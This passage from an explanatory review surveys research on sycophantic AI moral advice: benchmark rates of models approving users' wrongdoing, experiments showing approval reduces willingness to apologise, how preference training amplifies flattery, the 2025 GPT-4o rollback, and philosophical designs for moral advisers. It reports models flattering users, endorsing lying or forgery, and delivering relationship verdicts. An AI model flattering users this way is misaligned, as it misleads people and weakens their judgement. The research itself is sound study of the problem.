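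On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. A model with consistent moral standards should usually favour one side, even if its standards differ from Reddit's. Clearing both narrators may still be reasonable in some pairs, because two people can quarrel without either being in the wrong, and a rewritten story may make the wrongdoing look less serious than it was.

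*ELEPHANT* also covers subtler kinds of approval. The researchers used GPT-4o to label replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and compared the models' replies with human ones.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Hedged instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

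The seller's chatbot made the third mistake. This mistake is the hardest to spot because accepting someone's framing is usually right, judging by the human figure.

### How often models approve of what people did

Many of the same researchers then studied approval of actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used a language model to identify replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated

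action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

| What users described | Number | Models' average rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday problems, asking for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Conflicts in which Reddit judged them in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | Not given |

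The technology news site The Decoder describes one of the Reddit conflicts. Someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's headline finding is that models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of requests, which were 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. Only the first gap compares models with people who could have either approved or disapproved. The human approval rate for the Reddit conflicts is zero because the researchers chose posts whose authors the community had condemned.

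The formula also leaves out the majority of replies, which neither approved nor disapproved. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about potentially harmful acts took an explicit position. If 47% of those approved, the model explicitly endorsed about one act in ten. That is still a lot of approval for lying and forgery, but much less than 47%.

### What approval does to the person who gets it

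Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had approved. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up either to approve or to criticise. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

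Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
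| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair was 28%, 21% and 10% lower, in relative terms, after approval. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of participants' messages to the other person after criticism, compared with 50% after approval. Neither a warmer, more human style nor labelling the reply as coming from an AI significantly changed these effects. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

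No group in these experiments got a neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have owed no apology. If so, the approving model gave them the better advice.

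People rated the approving model's replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in the first and third experiments were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. In Maier and colleagues' £97 donation experiment, people who felt that an adviser agreed with them also tended to see the adviser as less manipulative. This held equally for human and AI advisers.

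### Was Reddit too harsh a comparison?

Maier and colleagues object that the human replies in the *Science* study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. Van Nuenen makes a similar point about Reddit's relationship forum, whose advice is probably more extreme than what friends or family would give. Cheng and colleagues checked their Reddit results against the judgements of paid online participants and report that the findings held, but those participants were also judging strangers in writing, without having to talk to them.

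The donation experiment offers a fairer comparison, because human and AI advisers had similar instructions and talked live to people facing the same decision. The models still affirmed the person's plan far more often, in 87% of conversations against 47% for human advisers. Outright challenges were rare from both models (0%) and humans (3%). So people are more agreeable in conversation than Reddit suggests, though less so than models. However, keeping most of a lottery prize isn't misconduct, and human advisers might be quicker to object to a forged signature.

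The model's approval didn't detectably change what people donated. This is weak evidence that approval is harmless, because an adviser who approves of whatever people already plan to do should leave their average donation about the same. The *Science* experiments compared approval with criticism, whereas the donation experiment compared an agreeable model with no adviser. The harm may come mainly from people missing out on good advice, which would fit both results. Neither study followed people into a real dispute to see whether an approving chatbot stopped them from apologising.

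### How user ratings can reward approval

If people rate approving replies more highly, a developer that trains a model on their ratings may teach it to approve. Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how it can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's learned score and *β* is how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If all approving replies have one score and all critical replies another, then

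odds of approval after training = odds before × *e*^(*β*(*r*(approve) − *r*(criticise)))

Suppose raters prefer the approving reply 54% of the time. Under the usual scoring rule, that gives it an advantage of ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. If the raters' bias stays the same and only *β* changes, a model that approved half the time before training would approve 54% of the time with *β* = 1, 69% with *β* = 5 and 83% with *β* = 10.

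Real replies vary in many ways besides approval, so the effect depends on whether approving replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that this overrepresentation was common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Real preference data contain a bias roughly as large as the one in the example. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined advice requests in three preference datasets and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. They found no significant difference in how often the replies accepted the user's framing, so ratings may not explain why models accept it.

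In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o left the model "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

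Training on preferences may only add to sycophancy that models already show. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On a set of *ELEPHANT* measures, the models scored 41 to 53% after learning to predict text, 75 to 84% after training on example answers, and 74 to 88% after training on preferences. Across three different tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

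These were small models, and the example answers may have come from chatbots that had already been through preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, which suggests that the later training still contributes. But if Yang and colleagues are right, developers can't blame the problem on users' vanity, because developers choose the example answers.

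Removing flattering examples may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of answers written by two other models. The trained model's sycophancy depended strongly on how much those two differed in sycophancy, even though no example contained sycophantic agreement. Filtering the data helped only when the researchers removed a large part of it.

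### What developers have tried

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic, which the *ELEPHANT* results support only in part. GPT-5 told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault about half as often as GPT-4o did, but it accepted the user's framing in about 95% of statements that rested on questionable assumptions, the highest rate of the 11 models.

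Cheng and colleagues tested several remedies in *ELEPHANT*. Telling a model to be less validating "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't work well, because the model tended to apply the instruction to every request or to none. Rewriting the user's story in the third person worked better. In conflicts where the narrator was at fault, it cut GPT-4o's excess validation, compared with human replies, from 76 points to 32, but the model's excess acceptance of the narrator's framing rose from 34 to 41. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies also reduced validation and hedging, but did little about framing. That isn't surprising, since a third-person account of the car sale still leaves out what the seller knew, and the model would have to ask him about it.

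Letting a model reason before it answers may make it less likely to approve what the user already wants. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less two-sided approval in DeepSeek R1, which does this.

The most recent measurements are in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), which uses replies collected in April and May 2026. Most researchers test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, but the public mostly uses apps and websites. Klem and Peters gave the same 1,000 two-sided conflicts to four models through both types of access.

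| Cleared both narrators | Through the API | Through the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Ordinary users of three of the four models got more two-sided approval than a typical study would have detected. Companies add instructions to consumer products, often to make them warmer, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell whether this caused the difference. The API figures also show no steady improvement on the models in *ELEPHANT*. Gemini's rate is slightly lower than its predecessor's and ChatGPT's is close to GPT-5's, but Claude's and DeepSeek's are higher. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model during the study, so even these figures describe products that many people no longer use.

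Klem and Peters also measured validation, hedging and framing, but those results are less reliable because GPT-4o judged the replies. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, GPT-4o agreed with them only 64 to 73% of the time. It also judged that 52% of those replies accepted the framing, compared with 30% for the annotators. The two-sided test doesn't need GPT-4o to judge replies, because the models answer only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

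### The model that blames everyone

A model could get a perfect score on the two-sided test by telling every narrator that they were in the wrong. Developers who try to eliminate approval can end up with a model that does nearly this, which would also break their own rules against moralising. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted both mistaken approval and mistaken blame in *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the *ELEPHANT* paper. Gemini 1.5 Flash looked best at recognising wrongdoing, clearing only 18% of the people Reddit had condemned, but it also blamed 47% of those Reddit had cleared.

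Asking for blunt advice can make a model's judgments less accurate. When the researchers asked for direct advice "even if critical", a mid-sized Llama model cleared 8% of the people in the wrong, down from 34%, but it blamed 77% of the people who had done nothing wrong, up from 38%. Its overall accuracy fell from 64% to 57%. GPT-4o handled the request better. It cleared 41% of the people in the wrong, down from 52%, and blamed 10% of those who had done nothing wrong, up from 5%.

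Wrongly blaming the user can also do harm. If someone whose partner mistreats them asks whether they were wrong to complain, a model that has learned to find fault with the user could persuade them to apologise. A good adviser therefore has to judge each case, which is harder to train than a general tendency to be kind or severe.

### How this differs from handing over the cheating

A buyer can end up with the same repair bill whether the seller delegated the cheating to an AI or had an AI adviser approve it, but the two affect the seller differently. Delegating makes the seller feel less guilty about cheating, though they may still know it is wrong. A sycophantic adviser reduces guilt by convincing the seller that there is little to feel guilty about.

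The person may sincerely believe they asked for guidance and got it. Participants in the *Science* study often described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Asking "Was I wrong?" seems conscientious, so the person has less reason to suspect what they are asking for than someone who sets a dial to "maximise profit".

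This makes some safeguards against dishonest delegation less useful. A company can require users to spell out their instructions, or train a model to refuse orders to cheat, but the seller's question contains no such order. It would be better for the model to ask, before giving an opinion, what the buyer would say about the sale or whether he had known about the fault.

Some users who get approval are insincere. If the seller admits that he knew about the gearbox, gets a critical reply, deletes the admission and asks again, he is using the model much as people use moral wiggle room. The second conversation would look the same as one with a seller who had forgotten to mention that he knew.

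## What reliance on AI moral advice does to responsibility and judgement

Before ChatGPT, philosophers proposed artificial moral advisers that were close to the opposite of a chatbot that approves of whatever the user wants. One would hold people to their own values, and another would question them until they worked out an answer for themselves. Both proposals must address the worry that people who let a machine do part of their moral thinking will get worse at it or feel less responsible for the result.

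### An adviser that applies the user's own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with cases in which people have moral principles but lack the time, the facts or the consistency to apply them. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. A shopper who wants free-range eggs chooses by the picture on the box. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not.

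The proposed adviser would work like a restaurant app. The user asks for somewhere close and cheap, and adds that any meat must come from non-intensive farms. The software gathers the facts, compares the options with these criteria and recommends the best match, perhaps with a ranked list of alternatives. Many people couldn't state their principles this neatly, so the software could also work out rules from their answers to questions about what they think is right in various situations.

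In the formula for prescriptive advice, the user would supply *V*, the score for each outcome, and the machine would find the action that scores best. Every recommendation therefore depends on the user's principles, so "you ought to disclose the fault" means "if these are your principles, you ought to disclose the fault". Giubilini and Savulescu contrast this with the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser would also be impartial and consistent, but would let each user decide what counts as moral. They argue that this would strengthen autonomy, because people would act more often on values they really hold.

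The man with the faulty gearbox could benefit from such an adviser if he believes in honest dealing but has persuaded himself that a test drive is enough. The adviser would apply his principle to the fault he is avoiding. But if he has told it that he owes strangers nothing, it will consistently advise him to keep quiet.

Giubilini and Savulescu also say that people sometimes judge correctly but fail to act on that judgement out of weakness of will. Better information does little to help people like those in the die-roll experiment, who already knew which report was honest.

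### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argue against letting machines make moral decisions for people. They think morality would die if everyone simply obeyed the machine. People also disagree about which moral theory a machine should follow, and its designers may make mistakes or favour their own interests. A system with fixed values would prevent moral progress. One built in the nineteenth century, for example, might have preserved that century's views about slavery and the role of women.

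Lara and Deckers also deny that a computer can make moral judgements at all. In their example, Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, finds animals on an island that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. A computer with a rule about mussels would tell him to cook them. Geoff might notice that the animals were communicating with him, be moved by this, and change his mind. They think that noticing such things takes emotional sensitivity, which computers lack. Part of this argument is outdated, because it assumes that a computer relies on factors somebody specified in advance, and a language model can respond to details nobody listed. Their claim that moral judgement requires feeling doesn't depend on that assumption.

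Their alternative is a Socratic assistant, which would use dialogue to help people examine their own reasoning. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI could improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it made them better at deciding for themselves, instead of influencing their behaviour directly. By this standard, a digital nudge (a website or app feature that steers people towards one choice) can fail even if it changes behaviour as intended. Suppose a car-sales site ticks "gearbox fault" by default in listings for models known to have one. More sellers would disclose the fault, but they wouldn't get any better at seeing why they should, and they might be no more likely to disclose faults on a site without the feature.

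After ChatGPT made such systems seem feasible, a researcher told Nautilus that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though companies had approached Lara about it. An ordinary chatbot can already act as a Socratic assistant if a user or business tells it to ask questions and withhold its opinion.

Like the Socratic assistant, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would ask questions, which they expected to help people develop morally. It would then make a recommendation, whereas the Socratic assistant would leave the conclusion to the user. Even so, the Socratic assistant's questions can influence that conclusion. "What would the buyer say if she knew?" and "Didn't she have every chance to inspect the car?" push the seller in opposite directions. In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings without ever revealing which side it was on.

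### Deference, lost practice and shared values

Critics of AI advisers object that people will adopt moral views without understanding them. In experiments, a recommendation without reasons persuaded people about as well as one with reasons, which suggests that this already happens. Defenders can answer that people have always deferred to parents, friends and clergy, often sensibly, and that an adviser working from the user's own values only reports what those values imply. But a seller who discloses a fault because an AI told him to may not know what to do when the next buyer asks about a different fault, such as rust.

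A related fear is that moral judgement fades without practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that losing a skill isn't always a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need in order to see the world accurately or to judge it by their own values, and moral judgement seems to be one of these. A better reply to this fear is that an adviser can provide practice if it makes the user do some of the work, as a good teacher does.

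The objection most specific to AI concerns scale. A friend with odd moral views misleads a few people, but a bias in a popular model can reach everyone who asks it the same question. Giubilini and Savulescu's design avoids this in principle, because users supply the values. In practice, somebody still has to choose which questions the software asks and how it turns the answers into rules, and today's chatbots come with defaults that their developers wrote. Competition between developers would give people a choice of values, but Lara and Deckers argue that it would make disagreement worse, because people who let different machines make their moral judgements would have no way of reaching agreement. Their argument applies only to people who obey a machine completely, since people who consult one can still argue with each other.

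### Who gets the blame

In October 2024, a lawyer who had relied on AI tools for advice submitted legal documents containing false information, and a judge recommended a $15,000 fine. Leib and colleagues open their study of punishment with this case. They asked whether following an AI's advice reduces the blame for selfish behaviour, and whether following a human's advice reduces it more.

The people facing punishment had chosen between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a charity. Each point an evaluator spent on punishment cost the evaluator 4p and the other person 12p. At these rates, selfish advice lowered the average fine from about 65p to 52p. The selfish choice had earned £1.60 more than the generous one, so people who made it kept most of the extra money, on average, whether or not they had received selfish advice.

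Leib and colleagues had predicted that people would be punished less for following selfish advice from a human than from an AI, because a human adviser can take more of the blame. But evaluators spent about the same number of points punishing people who had followed selfish human advice (4.35) as those who had followed selfish AI advice (4.33). This null result is more convincing than most in the field, because the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction. However, each evaluator judged every combination of behaviour and adviser, so some may have treated the two advisers alike to be consistent.

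On average, the evaluators held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the person who acted) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the person followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and the two-point gap was evidently too small to affect how much people would pay to punish someone.

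Ignoring good advice increased the punishment, whoever the adviser was. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a seller who hides a gearbox fault after a chatbot advised him to disclose it will look worse than one who never asked, and there may be a record of the conversation. Evaluators also spent slightly more points punishing generous people who had rejected selfish advice (about 2.2) than generous people who had received no advice (1.9), so some of the punishment seems to have been for ignoring advice of any kind.

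These results concern blame from other people. People's own sense of responsibility may work differently, but Leib and colleagues report that participants in their die-roll study felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser about as much as with a human one. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice to an algorithm's. Unlike a delegate, a human or AI adviser leaves the final act to the person.

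### Handing over moral judgement in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

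A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations to which the question was barely relevant, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and summarised what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's messages. The ratings for value judgements are defined below, with the frequencies from Anthropic's account of the study.

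| Rating | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's view on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | About 1 in 2,100 |

Moderate and severe cases together make up about one in 190 conversations. They are more common when people ask for advice, since about 40% of the conversations involved software development. If all these cases fell within the 6% of conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance, they would make up about one in 11 of those. This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from different months and a different way of counting.

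In one typical group of severe cases, the AI acted as what the researchers call a "moral arbiter" of romantic relationships. In conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation". The AI called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users rarely objected, and some ended relationships based on these verdicts. In another group, covering disputes with neighbours, employers and institutions, the AI divided the blame by percentage.

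Van Nuenen found that models were reluctant to tell Reddit users to leave a partner. The two findings are compatible, because Van Nuenen studied single replies from other models, and these conversations are a small minority chosen for their severity. A model may start out cautious and become much more definite after dozens of requests for a verdict, which tests with one question and one answer would miss.

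The frequencies don't measure how often the moral advice was bad. In a further test, the researchers counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, but not a reply that sent users back to their own values. A model that told the seller "yes, you have to tell the buyer" would fail this test, though most people would call that good advice. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and each person has to discover them, which is close to Lara's position. Someone who thinks that certain things are simply wrong will find some of these conversations less worrying than Sharma and colleagues do.

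The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The researchers looked for signs, such as regret, that the advice had led people away from their values. For actions, they found such signs in about 0.018% of conversations, in which users had sent partners or relatives messages written by the AI and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no such cases for value judgements in the main sample. However, they could detect one only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed regret, and a person who has gradually taken on someone else's values may never notice. The study therefore measured how often people hand over moral judgement, but it did not test the fear that this changes their values.

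In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. That share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether people relied on Claude more or different people left ratings.

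Because users approve of verdicts, training on their ratings could teach models to give verdicts, just as it could teach sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a scoring model of the kind developers use in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. It is reassuring that this kind of training didn't make the problem much worse, but the result also means that it wouldn't correct the problem.

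### Following advice without feeling better

People who ask for a verdict may still ignore it, but in one study most reported following an AI's advice on personal problems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

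In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed them. People may readily say they followed advice to do something they had half planned already, such as taking more walks. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence that people act on advice about their problems in particular, though it also relies on their own reports.

People didn't seem to be more careful when the stakes were higher. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when the researchers' software rated the stakes as high, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised action was. Giving the model personal information about the user slightly raised the share who said they had followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it.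 The researchers don't know why, but suggest these groups may have raised problems that were easier to advise on.

Following the advice brought no particular benefit. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. In both groups, those who followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who didn't. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better.

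None of this advice was specifically moral, and well-being would be a poor test of moral advice anyway. A seller who admits to a faulty gearbox may end up poorer and no happier, but still have done the right thing. The study does show that people can rely on an AI's advice without benefiting much from it. Participants also chose what to talk about, and following most of the advice probably required little sacrifice, which helps to explain why 75.6% could follow advice here when the £97 donation experiment found no measurable effect.

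Long-term effects on judgement are harder to study. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model every day for five days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them more than its knowledge about them did. The paper also cites research in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with human company. But everyone in the five-day study talked to an AI, so it can't show how judgement develops without one.

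Researchers could test whether people lose moral skill by giving one group an adviser that makes recommendations, another a Socratic adviser, and a third no AI, for several months. All three groups would then face unfamiliar dilemmas alone. Researchers would need to score whether people noticed the important facts and could explain their choices, because scoring agreement with a preferred answer would reward people who had memorised the adviser's opinions. If the group given recommendations did worst, that would directly support the worry that people lose moral skill through lack of practice. The main argument for Socratic advisers would be in doubt if the Socratic group did no better than the group without AI.

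### Could moral AI undermine itself?

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, present a mathematical model in which AI that makes people behave better gradually reduces the number of people who want it. An experiment lasting a few months could not detect such an effect. The model's "moral AI" acts for its user and cannot cheat. The alternative is an unconstrained AI, which leaves the user free to choose.

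Strangers meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Selfish people care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, which raises its value to 6, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than earn 5 by defecting. Players can see which AI a stranger uses, but not which type of person the stranger is.

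Suppose 40% of the population are conditional cooperators. With these payoffs, they cooperate only if the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Without AI, that likelihood is at most 40%, because the other 60% are selfish and always defect. Everyone therefore defects and earns 1, including people who would have liked to cooperate.

Moral AI solves this problem for some of them. A conditional cooperator who uses it gives a visible guarantee, and another conditional cooperator who sees the guarantee will cooperate in return. A selfish person who sees it will defect and take 5. Conditional cooperators accept this risk as long as there are enough people like them. They don't all adopt moral AI, because those who keep their freedom can still cooperate with anyone who has given the guarantee. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and *x* is between one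 sixth and one half, the proportion of them who use moral AI is

1 − (1 − *x*) / (5*x*)

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. Satisfaction doesn't count towards this, only earnings. Their formulas give the following results:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Proportion of them using moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
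|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selfish people earn more in the first three rows because they can exploit users of moral AI. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, which makes moral AI less attractive to those who remain. Once they fall to one sixth of the population, nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects, as they did before AI. But without moral AI, conditional cooperators would still have made up 40% of the population, because everyone would have earned the same.

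If people can tell only 80% of the time which AI a stranger uses, the guarantee is less valuable, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at about 21%. Their share falls further, to about 16%, if the moral AI leaves its user free to cheat one time in ten, because this makes it more attractive to conditional cooperators.

Letting people refuse to deal with each other can make a much larger difference. In one stable outcome, everyone uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody will deal with them, and both types earn 3. Ao and Wu show that selfish people do better in other possible outcomes, and their model can't predict which outcome will occur. Most real markets allow refusal. A car buyer, for example, can walk away.

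Ao and Wu's argument is theoretical, with no data on whether moral AI exposes its users to exploitation. The decline depends on the assumption that higher earnings make a type of person more common. The argument also doesn't transfer easily from delegates to advisers, because it requires a commitment that other people can see. If a chatbot tells the seller to disclose the fault, the buyer has no guarantee that he will, because he can ignore the advice and she never sees it.
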